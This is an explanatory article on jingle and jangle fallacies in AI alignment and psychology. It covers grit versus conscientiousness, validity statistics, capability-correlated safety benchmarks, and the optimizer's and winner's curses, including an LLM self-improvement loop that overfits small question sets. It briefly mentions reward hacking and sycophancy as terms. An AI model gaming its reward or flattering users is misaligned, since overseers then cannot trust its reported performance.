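# When Differently Named Phenomena in AI Alignment and Other Fields Are the Same Thing

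## What it means to say that two terms name one phenomenon

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems behave as their designers and users intend. Many of its terms resemble older ones from economics, psychology or the study of how people work with machines. Researchers often conclude that two such terms name the same thing, for example that "reward hacking" in AI is what economists call the principal-agent problem. If they are right, alignment researchers can use decades of findings and remedies from the older field, but otherwise the borrowed remedies may fail without anyone knowing why.

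Psychologists have names for the two ways of misjudging whether two things are the same. The jingle fallacy is assuming that they are the same because they share a name, as when a shopper who wants ordinary milk buys almond milk because both cartons say "milk". The jangle fallacy is assuming that they differ because they have different names, as when a diner takes aubergine and eggplant for two vegetables. Both examples come from Rudnev (2025), *Naming measurement instruments*.

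The terms "jingle fallacy" and "jangle fallacy" come from the early literature on educational and mental measurement. Some sources credit both to Truman Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927). But *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter et al., 2024) traces the jingle fallacy to a 1904 textbook by Edward Thorndike and only the jangle fallacy to Kelley, whose example was the pair "intelligence" and "achievement". According to the paper, both men blamed a loose link between a theory and its operationalization, the specific procedure a study uses to measure a construct. A construct is a property, such as intelligence or reading comprehension, that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from measurements.

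Reading comprehension is another modern example of a jingle. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* concerns two widely used comprehension tests, from the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test and the Nelson-Denny Reading Test. In two earlier studies by the same researchers, scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.21 and 0.15, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The readers were all average to very skilled, and a narrow range of ability lowers correlations, so the true overlap may be larger, but it would have to be much larger for the tests to be interchangeable.

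One example of a jangle is the many pairs of names that psychologists have given to fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, Güss and Powell (2026) concluded from the literature, a thought experiment and a computer analysis of the wording that the descriptions of these pairs are very similar at the core.

The psychologist Jack Block described the harm each fallacy does in a 1995 passage, reproduced in Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020). The jingle fallacy "suggests agreements that do not exist", and the jangle fallacy leads researchers to reinvent old constructs under new labels. Even specialists confuse the two. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which examines how researchers measure social concepts from text, warns that two papers may both report a measure of "bias" while measuring different things. It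 calls this a textbook setting for the jangle fallacy, but using one name for two things is the jingle fallacy.

### Seven claims that people make with the same words

"These are the same thing" can mean at least seven things, and people who disagree about a pair of terms are often defending different claims.

| Claim | What has to be true | Everyday pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same definition | The two terms have one meaning | Aubergine and eggplant |
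| Same instances | Every case of one is a case of the other | Triangles with three equal sides and triangles with three equal angles |
| Same mathematical structure | The same equations describe both, after a change of symbols | A weight on a spring and a simple electric circuit |
| Same causal mechanism | One kind of process produces both | Lightning and the spark from a doorknob |
| Same harmful result | Both end in the same damage | A burst pipe and a leaking roof |
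| One is a kind of the other | Every case of the first is a case of the second, but not the reverse | Influenza and viral infection |
| One is a cause of the other | The first brings about the second, at least sometimes | Drought and famine |

Two terms with the same definition must have the same instances, but terms with the same instances can have different definitions. Triangles with equal sides are the same triangles as those with equal angles, but this had to be proved. Saying that two phenomena have the same harmful result is a much weaker claim. A leaking pipe and a leaking roof both wet the floor, but a plumber can't mend the roof. The last two claims in the table, that one phenomenon is a kind of the other and that one causes the other, imply that the two are different. What doctors know about all viral infections applies to influenza, but much of what they know about influenza does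 not apply to measles. Similarly, a drought can pass without a famine, and a war can cause a famine when there is no drought.

The spring and the circuit are worth working through, because they match exactly in one sense and hardly at all in another. Hang a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, pull it down a little and let go. If *x* is its distance from the resting point and friction is negligible, its motion follows

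*m* × (acceleration of *x*) = −*k* × *x*.

Now connect a charged capacitor, which stores electric charge, to a coil of wire. The charge *q* flows back and forth, and if resistance is negligible it follows

*L* × (acceleration of *q*) = −(1/*C*) × *q*,

where *L* is the inductance of the coil (how strongly it resists a change in current), *C* is the capacitance, and "acceleration" again means the rate of change of a rate of change. Put *L* for *m*, 1/*C* for *k* and *q* for *x*, and the first equation becomes the second. Every result about the first then holds for the second. The weight takes a time of 2π√(*m*/*k*) to go down and come back, so the charge must take 2π√(*LC*), and quadrupling the inductance doubles the time just as quadrupling the mass does.

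The mechanisms of the spring and the circuit have almost nothing in common. Elastic metal pulls the weight back, while electric and magnetic fields drive the charge, so a catalogue of springs won't help a technician repair a faulty circuit. The match also breaks down if someone stretches the spring too far. Its pull no longer grows in proportion to the distance, so the spring equation fails and the results that depended on it are no longer justified.

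*A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* lists a view from the philosophy of science as one way to resolve jingle and jangle disputes. The view separates a theory's formal structure from the set of cases to which researchers mean to apply it. On this view, two theories can have the same structure but different intended cases, and there is no further fact about whether they are "really" the same.

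### Three tests

Anyone can check a claim of identical definition by reading the definitions. The claims about instances, structure and mechanism are harder to check. Psychologists use statistical tests to measure how far two questionnaires overlap, but many of the pairs of terms in AI alignment have no questionnaires. Three other tests are more useful for those pairs.

A double dissociation is evidence that each of two phenomena can occur or change without the other. Some stroke patients speak with great difficulty but understand most of what they hear, while others speak fluently but understand little, so producing speech and understanding it cannot be a single ability. Two phenomena that doubly dissociate may still share a cause, and if no double dissociation has been found, that may only mean that nobody has looked at the right cases.

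A structural mapping matches two models term by term so that the results of one also hold in the other, as with the spring and the circuit. The psychologist Dedre Gentner published a "structure-mapping" framework for analogy in 1983, but a mapping must meet a stricter standard than a good analogy to carry a theorem across, because every assumption behind the theorem needs a counterpart in the other model. Even then, the mapping does not show that either model fits the world, or that the same process is at work in both cases.

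A transfer test checks whether a finding or remedy from one field also works in the other, as it should if the two phenomena are the same. If researchers carried the remedy over properly, a clear failure is evidence against a shared mechanism. A success does not prove a shared mechanism, because the same remedy can work on problems with different causes.

### Why names mislead in AI research

Some machine learning terms recur in these disputes. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that have had further training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and a rule called the reward function gives the results a numerical score. The training procedure then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

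No one can write a rule that defines a good answer to every question, so developers of chatbots also train them on human preferences. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people would choose, and its predictions serve as the reward. The predicted choice is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal someone cares about, which here is a helpful and truthful answer. Goodhart's law is a warning about proxies, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

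Several of these words had ordinary meanings first, and that causes trouble. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) described two habits that are still easy to find. One is the suggestive definition, in which researchers choose a new technical term that has a strong everyday meaning, and so bring in connotations they never argue for. The paper's examples include techniques named "curiosity" and "fear". The other is overloading, in which researchers take a term with a precise meaning and use it for something else. In the fairness literature, for instance, researchers had applied "disparate impact", the name of a complex legal doctrine, to simple equations about the statistics of a model's predictions.

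Their list also includes "reading comprehension", which they wrote was once a grand challenge for AI and had come to mean accurate prediction on particular datasets. The phrase already covers two weakly related tests for human readers, and in machine learning it means something else again. A comparison of "reading comprehension" in people and machines can therefore mistake what was measured in either or both.

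The complaint goes back to at least 1976, when the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized colleagues for giving the main loop of a program a name like "understand". He advised them to call it G0034 and then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implemented some part of understanding. TurnTrout, an alignment researcher, quotes that advice and applies it to the field's own vocabulary, including "agent", "optimal" and "reward". In ordinary life a reward is something a person wants, but in reinforcement learning it is a number that the training procedure uses to change the system. Whether the trained system wants reward is a separate question. TurnTrout thinks that "reward optimizes the AI, but AI probably won't optimize the reward". Someone who disagrees can still accept that the answer should not be inferred from the word "reward".

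LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, go further and argue that speakers benefit from using two senses of a word at once. They call this strategic polysemy, where polysemy means that one word has several related senses. An AI company can let the public understand a word in its broad, human sense, then fall back on the narrow technical sense when a critic objects, a practice they coin the word "glosslighting" to describe. One of their examples is "hallucination", which in medicine means a vivid perception of something that is not there and in AI means a false or invented output. A headline can then report an executive's claim that AI models "hallucinate less than humans", as if both were measured on the same scale.

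On this account, mixed audiences and the rewards for exciting claims are enough to produce the deception, even if nobody intends it. This makes the argument more plausible but also harder to test, since an innocent ambiguity and a strategic one can look alike on the page. Headlines and company descriptions show that people use the wide senses, but not how many readers those senses mislead. The wide sense may also sometimes fit. Whether a system that writes out intermediate steps is "reasoning" depends on evidence about the system, not on the history of the word.

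These critics mostly worry about jingles, where an AI term shares its name with something human. Jangles have a different source. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rigor in AI* that research communities that neglect earlier literature risk turning inward and developing their own terminology and accepted claims. Such a community will rediscover things and give them new names. Trying to avoid jingles can also create jangles, because a neutral new word without human connotations makes it harder for readers in psychology or economics to recognize a phenomenon they already know.

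### What a merger can lose

Merging two terms can erase a difference that the newer one was coined to mark. *Beyond redundancy* (Hartman, 2026) argues that organizational psychology has worried too much about jangles (different names for the same thing) and too little about jingles (one name for different things), partly because standard statistics detect redundancy more easily. Researchers who expect redundancy then dismiss real differences and merge concepts they should clarify. One of Hartman's examples is commitment to an employer. People may stay in a job because they are attached to it, because they feel they ought to, or because they would lose too much by leaving. One meta-analysis found a correlation of about 0.63 between attachment and obligation, and much weaker correlations between either of them and the expected losses from leaving. A single score for "commitment" would not distinguish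 employees who stay only for the pension from those who stay for other reasons.

Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, are more sympathetic to eliminating redundant constructs. They use language models to compare the wording of psychological measures, and they report a scheme that would cut the number of constructs in a large set of personality measures by 75%. But they add that similar wording does not make two constructs identical. In their example, a person's feeling of being stressed and the body's release of the hormone cortisol are close in meaning, but a theory may still need to distinguish them. They also note that research communities can have legitimate reasons for dividing the same subject into different constructs.

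In AI, "bug" and "misalignment" can both describe a system doing something its developers did not intend. LaCroix and colleagues observe that people called this a bug when it happened in older, hand-written AI programs. A programmer can often find and correct the faulty line in such a program, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and there is usually no such line to find. LaCroix and colleagues connect the newer word with a shift from debugging code before release to managing the behaviour of large systems after it. Someone who wants to replace "misalignment" with "bug" would have to show that the difference between hand-written programs and trained models does not affect the remedy.

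## How psychologists test whether two constructs are one: grit and conscientiousness

Psychologists have argued for years over whether grit and conscientiousness are the same trait. Grit is the tendency to pursue a distant goal with sustained effort and passion. Conscientiousness, one of the "Big Five" broad dimensions that personality researchers commonly use, is the tendency to be organized, hard-working and dependable. Angela Duckworth of the University of Pennsylvania made grit famous with a TED talk and a best-selling book. Her critics think she gave a new name to conscientiousness, which psychologists had already studied for decades.

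### The case for grit and the case against it

Duckworth and her colleagues introduced the trait in *Grit* (2007) and compared grit scores with several kinds of success: the education of two groups of adults (1,545 and 690 people), the grades of 138 Ivy League undergraduates, whether 2,526 cadets in two classes stayed at the US Military Academy, and the rankings of 175 National Spelling Bee contestants. On average, grit accounted for 4% of the variance in success (a measure of how much people differed), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.20. Grit correlated highly with conscientiousness, but it still improved predictions after controlling for IQ and conscientiousness, which psychologists call incremental validity.

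Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms then pooled 584 results from 88 independent samples, covering 66,807 people, in the meta-analysis *Much ado about grit* (2016). After correcting for measurement error, they estimated a correlation of 0.84 between grit and conscientiousness, so the two would share about 71% of their variance (0.84 squared). The correlation between grit and academic success was only 0.18. Once conscientiousness was known, the part of the grit scale about perseverance still helped to predict academic performance, but the part about consistent interests and the overall score did not. In a press release from Iowa State University (2016), Credé said many of the questions for the two traits were "almost word-for-word the same".

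Credé also found that people had misread a famous result. In 2009 Duckworth and Patrick Quinn wrote that cadets with grit scores one standard deviation above average were "99% more likely" to complete their first summer of training. NPR's *MacArthur 'Genius' Angela Duckworth Responds To A New Critique Of Grit* (2016) explained that the odds rose by 99%, not the probability. About 95% of all cadets finished, which is odds of 19 to 1. Raising those odds by 99% gives about 38 to 1, or a completion rate of about 97.4%.

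Duckworth accepted that correction and agreed that grit's effects were small to medium, but she didn't accept that grit was redundant. She preferred to call it "a member of the conscientiousness family" with predictive power of its own. So Credé was claiming that "grit" and "conscientiousness" mean roughly the same thing, while Duckworth was claiming that grit is a kind of conscientiousness.

The dispute mattered to schools because many were designing lessons to build grit. If grit is conscientiousness, what psychologists know about changing conscientiousness also applies to grit. Credé doubted that teachers could do much to change an established personality trait. Duckworth replied that some interventions had worked, particularly those that taught a "growth mindset" or effective practice. But a lesson on how to practise could improve results without making anyone grittier, so their success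 doesn't show that grit itself can change.

Another defence of grit is that the usual scale misses passion, which could make grit look like conscientiousness even though the full concept is different. *Why grit requires perseverance and passion to positively predict performance* (2018) used the usual scale to measure perseverance and a new scale to measure passion. The combination predicted supervisors' ratings of 422 employees and the grades of 248 students. But much of the earlier evidence for grit came from the usual scale, so if this defence is right, that evidence is about perseverance alone.

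### How the tests work

Two questionnaires can correlate because they measure the same trait, or because of how people answer questionnaires. Someone who tends to agree with any statement, or who wants to make a good impression, may score high on both.

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate these explanations. They wanted evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different ways of measuring one construct agree, and of discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different constructs do not agree too closely. Their multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations between at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Here is an invented example in which students rate themselves and their teachers rate them.

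| | Grit, student | Conscientiousness, student | Grit, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, student | 0.65 | | |
| Grit, teacher | 0.45 | 0.42 | |
| Conscientiousness, teacher | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Students and teachers agree to some extent about grit (0.45) and about conscientiousness (0.46), which is convergent validity. But students' grit scores correlate almost as strongly with teachers' ratings of conscientiousness (0.41), and students' conscientiousness scores with teachers' ratings of grit (0.42). If the traits were distinct, these two correlations might have been nearer 0.15. Discriminant validity is therefore poor, because students and teachers agree on little that is specific to grit. The largest correlations, 0.65 and 0.70, each link two traits that the same person rated. A researcher who had used only one method would see them as strong evidence of a jangle, but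 some of that correlation comes from the shared rater.

Random error has the opposite effect and makes correlations too low. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that does not come from random error, such as lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep. If the errors in two scores are unrelated, researchers can estimate the correlation between the underlying traits with a formula that goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904:

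corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second).

Suppose that two scales correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. The square root of the product of the reliabilities is about 0.75, and dividing 0.60 by this gives a corrected correlation of 0.80. The correction raises the shared variance from 36% to 64%. The result depends heavily on the reliabilities, which are themselves estimates. If they were really 0.70 and 0.60, the corrected correlation would be about 0.93, and a reader might reach a different verdict from the same data. The formula also can't remove errors that the two scores share. If a habit of agreeing with everything has raised the observed correlation, the division inflates it further.

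Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl added a broader test in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its nomological network, the set of lawful relations that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. Conscientiousness, for example, should correlate with better grades and higher income. If grit has the same relations, of the same strength, with everything researchers check, there is little reason to keep both constructs. Researchers would have a reason to keep them separate if grit predicted income and conscientiousness didn't, even if their questions looked alike.

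### Testing the parts separately

Schmidt, Lechner and Danner (2020), in *New wine in an old bottle?*, applied most of this to the facets, or parts, of the two traits. Grit has two facets: perseverance of effort ("I am a hard worker") and consistency of interest, which people lack if new projects distract them from old ones. The conscientiousness questionnaire measured productiveness, responsibility and organization. More than 1,200 German adults answered questions on both traits. The researchers estimated the correlations between facets after removing random measurement error, and separately modelled people's tendency to agree with any statement. They counted two facets as distinct only if the facets shared less than 90% of their variance, which means a correlation below about 0.95.

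| | Productiveness | Responsibility | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverance of effort | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Consistency of interest | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Perseverance was almost indistinguishable from productiveness. It was closer to productiveness than to consistency, the other half of grit, with which it correlated at 0.80. In a second analysis, the researchers removed what the facets shared with organization, and perseverance then correlated with productiveness at 0.95. Consistency was clearly distinct from every facet of conscientiousness.

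These results also show how much the correction for measurement error matters. The perseverance scale had a reliability of only 0.57 and the productiveness scale 0.73. By Spearman's formula, a true correlation of 0.94 between these scales would appear as roughly 0.61 in the raw scores. Someone who saw only the raw correlation might conclude that the scales measured related but different things.

The 0.95 cut-off is a convention. Productiveness and responsibility correlated at 0.91 in the same data, and psychologists still treat them as two facets. But Schmidt and colleagues also compared how the facets relate to age, education, income, life satisfaction, health and two kinds of intelligence. These relations were similar in direction and size for the facets of grit and those of conscientiousness, so they gave no strong reason to separate the two constructs either. Ponnock, Muenks and colleagues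 (2020), in *Grit and Conscientiousness*, reached a similar conclusion about adolescents by analysing individual questions instead of total scores.

This evidence best fits the view that perseverance is the same trait as productiveness, while consistency is another facet of conscientiousness. The overlap between perseverance and productiveness may also explain why perseverance helped predict academic performance in the meta-analysis even after the researchers had accounted for conscientiousness. A general conscientiousness score combines productiveness with organization, and being organized may matter less for grades than working hard. A scale that measures mostly productiveness could therefore predict grades better than the general score without measuring anything new.

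### Why one number can't settle the question

Two traits can be highly correlated without being the same trait. Cars with powerful engines tend to have large fuel tanks, but fitting a larger tank won't make a car faster. Traits can likewise correlate in one population because they share a cause. The correlation may not hold in another population, and changing one trait may not change the other.

A low correlation between two scales doesn't prove that they measure different traits. If two scales measure the same trait and each has a reliability of 0.50, they will correlate at only 0.50. *Grit and Chronic Pain* found a correlation of 0.46 between grit and conscientiousness, far below the meta-analysis's estimate, and found that grit explained variance in pain-related outcomes that conscientiousness did not. Grit may be more distinct among people with chronic pain, but unreliable scales could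 also produce a low correlation.

Measurement error can even make a redundant questionnaire appear to have incremental validity. Suppose two questionnaires measure the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.70, and the trait itself correlates at 0.30 with grades. Either questionnaire alone explains 6.3% of the variance in grades, while both together explain 7.4%, because averaging two noisy measurements cancels some of the noise. A researcher would find that the second questionnaire predicts grades beyond the first, although it measures nothing new. Finding that grit adds a little predictive power to conscientiousness is therefore weak evidence that the two differ, unless the analysis allows for measurement error.

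Duckworth and her colleagues first distinguished stamina over years from short-term self-control, such as resisting a temptation. That difference is also hard to see in a questionnaire that people fill in once. *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* likewise notes that grit and the constructs it overlaps with differ in theory and in timescale. A more direct test would be to follow people for years and look for a double dissociation, in which some people work hard every week but change goals every year, while others are disorganized and unreliable day to day but never give up one ambition.

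### Letting a language model compare the questions

Psychology has thousands of questionnaires, and nobody can give all of them to the same people, so Wulff and Mata compare only the wording. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the texts are. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

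The method compares the questions in each scale with those in other scales, and the names of the constructs with one another. Similar questions under different names suggest a jangle, and dissimilar questions under similar names suggest a jingle. Wulff and Mata described an analysis of 459 psychological measures in a conference talk, *Item Embeddings Clarify the Structure of Personality*. Their later study covered thousands of questions from several datasets, including the International Personality Item Pool, a large public collection. They found that embeddings could predict how people's scores on the measures correlate and could detect jingles and jangles automatically.

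The accuracy of the detection is harder to judge. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, writes that the analysis of the 459 scales gave some plausible-looking results, but the cut-off for calling a pair a fallacy was largely arbitrary. Calculating a proper error rate would require a list of pairs that experts agree are true jangles, and the grit dispute shows that experts may still disagree after years of research. Plisiecki also warns that embeddings from modern language models mix meaning with other features of a text, such as punctuation, capital letters and how common the words are.

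The deeper objection is that embeddings compare descriptions, not the things described, as the example of stress and cortisol showed. An ambitious person, an anxious one and a badly organized one might all truthfully say "I often work until midnight." Conversely, "I keep my promises" and "I am never late" use different words but may reflect one disposition. Success at predicting correlations does not fully answer this objection, because people also respond to a questionnaire's wording, so two similar questions will get similar answers whether or not the researchers have identified a real trait.

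Embeddings are therefore useful for choosing which pairs to investigate. If Credé is right about the wording, they would quickly flag the grit and conscientiousness scales, but they couldn't show whether people who persist for years are the same people who work hard this week. Wulff and Mata want to combine the computation with expert deliberation.

### When the subjects are AI models

Researchers can apply the same statistics to AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for testing models. Each model takes the place of a person, and its benchmark scores replace the questionnaire scores.

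There are far fewer AI models than people to test, and many models are closely related. Developers release several versions of one model, build on the same openly available models, and train on overlapping text from the web. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.60 across 30 models. If the models were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about 0.31 to 0.79. If they are really six families whose members behave almost identically, the sample size is effectively six and the interval runs from about −0.41 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be zero or nearly perfect. When two benchmarks for one trait disagree, as sycophancy benchmarks do, such a small sample also makes it hard to tell whether they measure different things under the same name (a jingle) or disagree by chance.

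Training data can also make scores on two benchmarks correlate when the benchmarks measure different things, just as respondents who tend to agree with any statement can make scores on two personality scales correlate. A model whose training text happened to include the questions and answers of both benchmarks will do well on both, whatever they are supposed to measure.

The largest problem is that models with more training and computing power do better on most tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, combined from its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores followed it. Many followed it closely, including those from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress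 on safety, which is what the title refers to. The models in the study are now old, and the exact correlations may not hold for current ones.

The study also showed that whether calibration looks like capability depends partly on which formula researchers use to measure it. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, correlated strongly with capability, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, correlated much less. The Brier score rewards a model for being right as well as for knowing how likely it is to be right, so a more capable model can improve its score without becoming better calibrated.

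Researchers can subtract the effect of capability with a partial correlation, which estimates how two scores would correlate among equally capable models. Suppose that two safety benchmarks correlate at 0.70 with each other and that each correlates at 0.80 with capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The partial correlation is

(0.70 − 0.64) ÷ √((1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.80²)) = 0.06 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.17.

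Subtracting capability has removed most of what seemed to be strong evidence that the benchmarks measure one thing, but it can also remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. A model that knows more can avoid more falsehoods, so knowledge may be part of what makes its answers truthful, and a score that excludes knowledge may no longer measure truthfulness.

AI researchers can copy a model, train the copies differently and test them all, which Duckworth and Credé could not do with people. If one kind of training changes only the first of two benchmark scores and another kind changes only the second, the scores do not measure a single property, even if they correlate at 0.90 across all released models.

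## Winner's curse, optimizer's curse and regression to the mean: sameness checked by mathematics

Algebra can settle some questions about sameness that questionnaires cannot. The 2014 forum essay *Why the tails come apart* explains why, for example, the tallest people are seldom the best basketball players. A commenter on the essay proposed that six terms describe essentially one statistical phenomenon: regression to the mean, the optimizer's curse, tails coming apart, the winner's curse, regressional Goodhart and the unilateralist's curse. The names come from statistics, the oil industry, decision analysis, philosophy and AI alignment, so if the commenter is right, this is an unusually large jangle.

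### Choosing a high score also chooses luck

Suppose that an employer picks trainees with a test. A person's score *M* is the sum of their ability *G*, which the employer cares about, and their luck on the day *E*, which has nothing to do with ability:

*M* = *G* + *E*.

Suppose a test score is the sum of ability and luck, each following a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an applicant scores 2, the expected values of ability and luck are both 1, because the two vary in the same way and add up to 2. An employer who takes the score at face value will be disappointed by 1 on average, even though the test is not biased for or against anyone.

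If ability and luck vary by different amounts, the split changes. For normal distributions,

expected *G* = average + reliability × (*M* − average),

where reliability has the same meaning as for the grit questionnaires. It is 0.5 in this example, because luck accounts for half of the variance in scores. If it were 0.8, the applicant's expected ability would be 1.6.

This is regression to the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other, whether or not anyone makes a choice based on them. If everyone who scored 2 takes a second test of the same kind, their average will be about 1, even if the employer hires none of them.

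Regressional Goodhart occurs when someone selects on a proxy and the goal falls short of the proxy because of regression to the mean. Alignment researchers use the term for one of four variants of Goodhart's law, and the other three involve more than noise. In the test example, the score is the proxy and ability is the goal, so the same equation describes both regressional Goodhart and regression to the mean. But regressional Goodhart also requires a person or program that uses the proxy to pursue the goal, so it is a kind of regression to the mean rather than another name for it.

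### The best of several estimates

The optimizer's curse affects someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave it that name and showed that the chosen option will disappoint on average even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. All three estimates fall below zero only one time in eight, so the highest is usually too high. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and because the chosen option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. With ten such options it would be 1.54.

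Differences between the options' true values reduce the expected disappointment, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures after a reader found an error in their simulation. If the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three units apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

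A short derivation connects the optimizer's curse with regression to the mean. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a version of it. Let the true values of *N* options vary with standard deviation *s*, and let the errors have standard deviation *e*. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²), and the highest will exceed the average by about *k* × √(*s*² + *e*²), where *k* is the expected highest of *N* standard normal draws. By regression to the mean, only a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of that lead is real. The rest is the optimizer's curse:

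expected disappointment = *e*²/(*s*² + *e*²) × *k* × √(*s*² + *e*²).

With three equally good options, *s* is 0, *e* is 1 and *k* is 0.85, which gives Smith and Winkler's answer. If *s* is 1 instead of 0, the best-looking option leads the average by 1.20, and half of that lead is real.

Animal breeders use the same equation. A cow may give a lot of milk because of her genes or because of good feed, and her calves inherit only the genes. If a breeder selects the best cows, the next generation's lead over the herd is the parents' lead multiplied by heritability, which takes the place of reliability. The structural mapping is exact, but feed is not a measurement error, and knowing how to breed cows won't help an employer write a better test.

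Hu and Tang also checked the mathematics on AI systems. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, and a program kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the first accepted rewrites showed gains that were on average 9.1 percentage points larger than their gains on 600 other questions. The mathematical model predicted a difference of 9.0 points, but its predictions for some individual settings were several points off. In one setting, the difference was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0.

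The model assumes fresh questions for each decision, but the program reused the same ones, so the theorem's result did not carry over. When a rewrite had to beat an earlier winner, the average overstatement was 5.2 points, while the formula for fresh questions gives 9.7. One possible explanation is that the earlier winner's score already included some luck, which made it harder to beat.

Smith and Winkler's name for this effect is one of several. Keith Brown described it in 1974 for companies choosing among investment projects, and in 1984 Richard Harrison and James March called it "postdecision surprise", a phrase Smith and Winkler put in their subtitle. The statistician Andrew Gelman, working with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, independently reached a similar result, which they published in 2007 as "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees". In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Gelman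 counted three citations of that paper in about twenty years and suspected that its "dry-as-dust title" was partly to blame. Psychologists have studied the effect too. In the four studies of *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers were overoptimistic about the alternatives they chose, apparently because they didn't realize that people are more likely to choose what they have overestimated.

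### Tails coming apart

*Why the tails come apart* is about whether the person ranked first on one list is also ranked first on another. The fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the very best. Measurement error doesn't explain this, because a fast serve is one part of playing well, not a noisy estimate of it.

The essay explains the pattern with an imaginary world in which wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, probably none of them is also exceptionally conscientious. But several hundred people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and a few of them will be conscientious enough to be richer than all ten.

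Population size therefore matters for ranks, but not for regression to the mean. An applicant who scores 2 on the employer's test has an expected ability of 1 whether there are two applicants or two million. With two applicants, the higher scorer is the more able one 75% of the time, but the chance that the top scorer is the most able falls towards zero as the number of applicants grows. The top scorer is still the best choice, since nobody else has a higher expected ability, and the essay gives the same advice about choosing a charity.

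### The winner's curse and rival bidders

Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) credits the idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote in 1971 about auctions of drilling rights. The rights are worth roughly the same to every company, because the amount of oil does not depend on who drills for it. Economists call this a common value. Each company makes its own estimate, and the one with the highest estimate tends to win, so the auction tends to select the company that overestimated the most. A collector who knows exactly what a painting is worth to them does not have this problem, because their valuation contains no error.

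Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse from the same rule, taking the highest of several noisy judgements. The judgements come from many bidders assessing one item in the winner's curse, and from one judge assessing many items in the optimizer's curse. If all bidders bid their estimates, a bidder with a perfect estimate and nine rivals wins only when all nine guess too low, about once in 500 auctions.

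Thaler distinguishes two harms. The winner may pay more than the item is worth, or may profit, but less than expected. The disappointing profit is much like the optimizer's curse, but the overpayment depends on what people bid as well as what they estimate. In one experiment, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

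The two curses also need different corrections. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate is 2. The table gives the expected true value.

| Number of options or bidders | Best-looking of several separate options | One item, for the highest of several bidders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
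| 10 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

If the options are separate, low estimates for the others are no evidence about the one that looks best. But rival bidders have all estimated the same item, so nine lower estimates are evidence that the highest one is too high. A careful bidder works out what the item would be worth assuming their own estimate is the highest, then bids below that to leave room for a profit.

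The best bid is hard to work out because having more rivals affects it in two opposing ways. A bidder must bid higher to win, but winning is also stronger evidence that the bidder has overestimated the item's value. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, small groups earned about 65% of the profit that theory predicted. Larger groups lost $0.88 per auction when theory predicted a profit of $4.68, because people bid more aggressively when theory called for lower bids.

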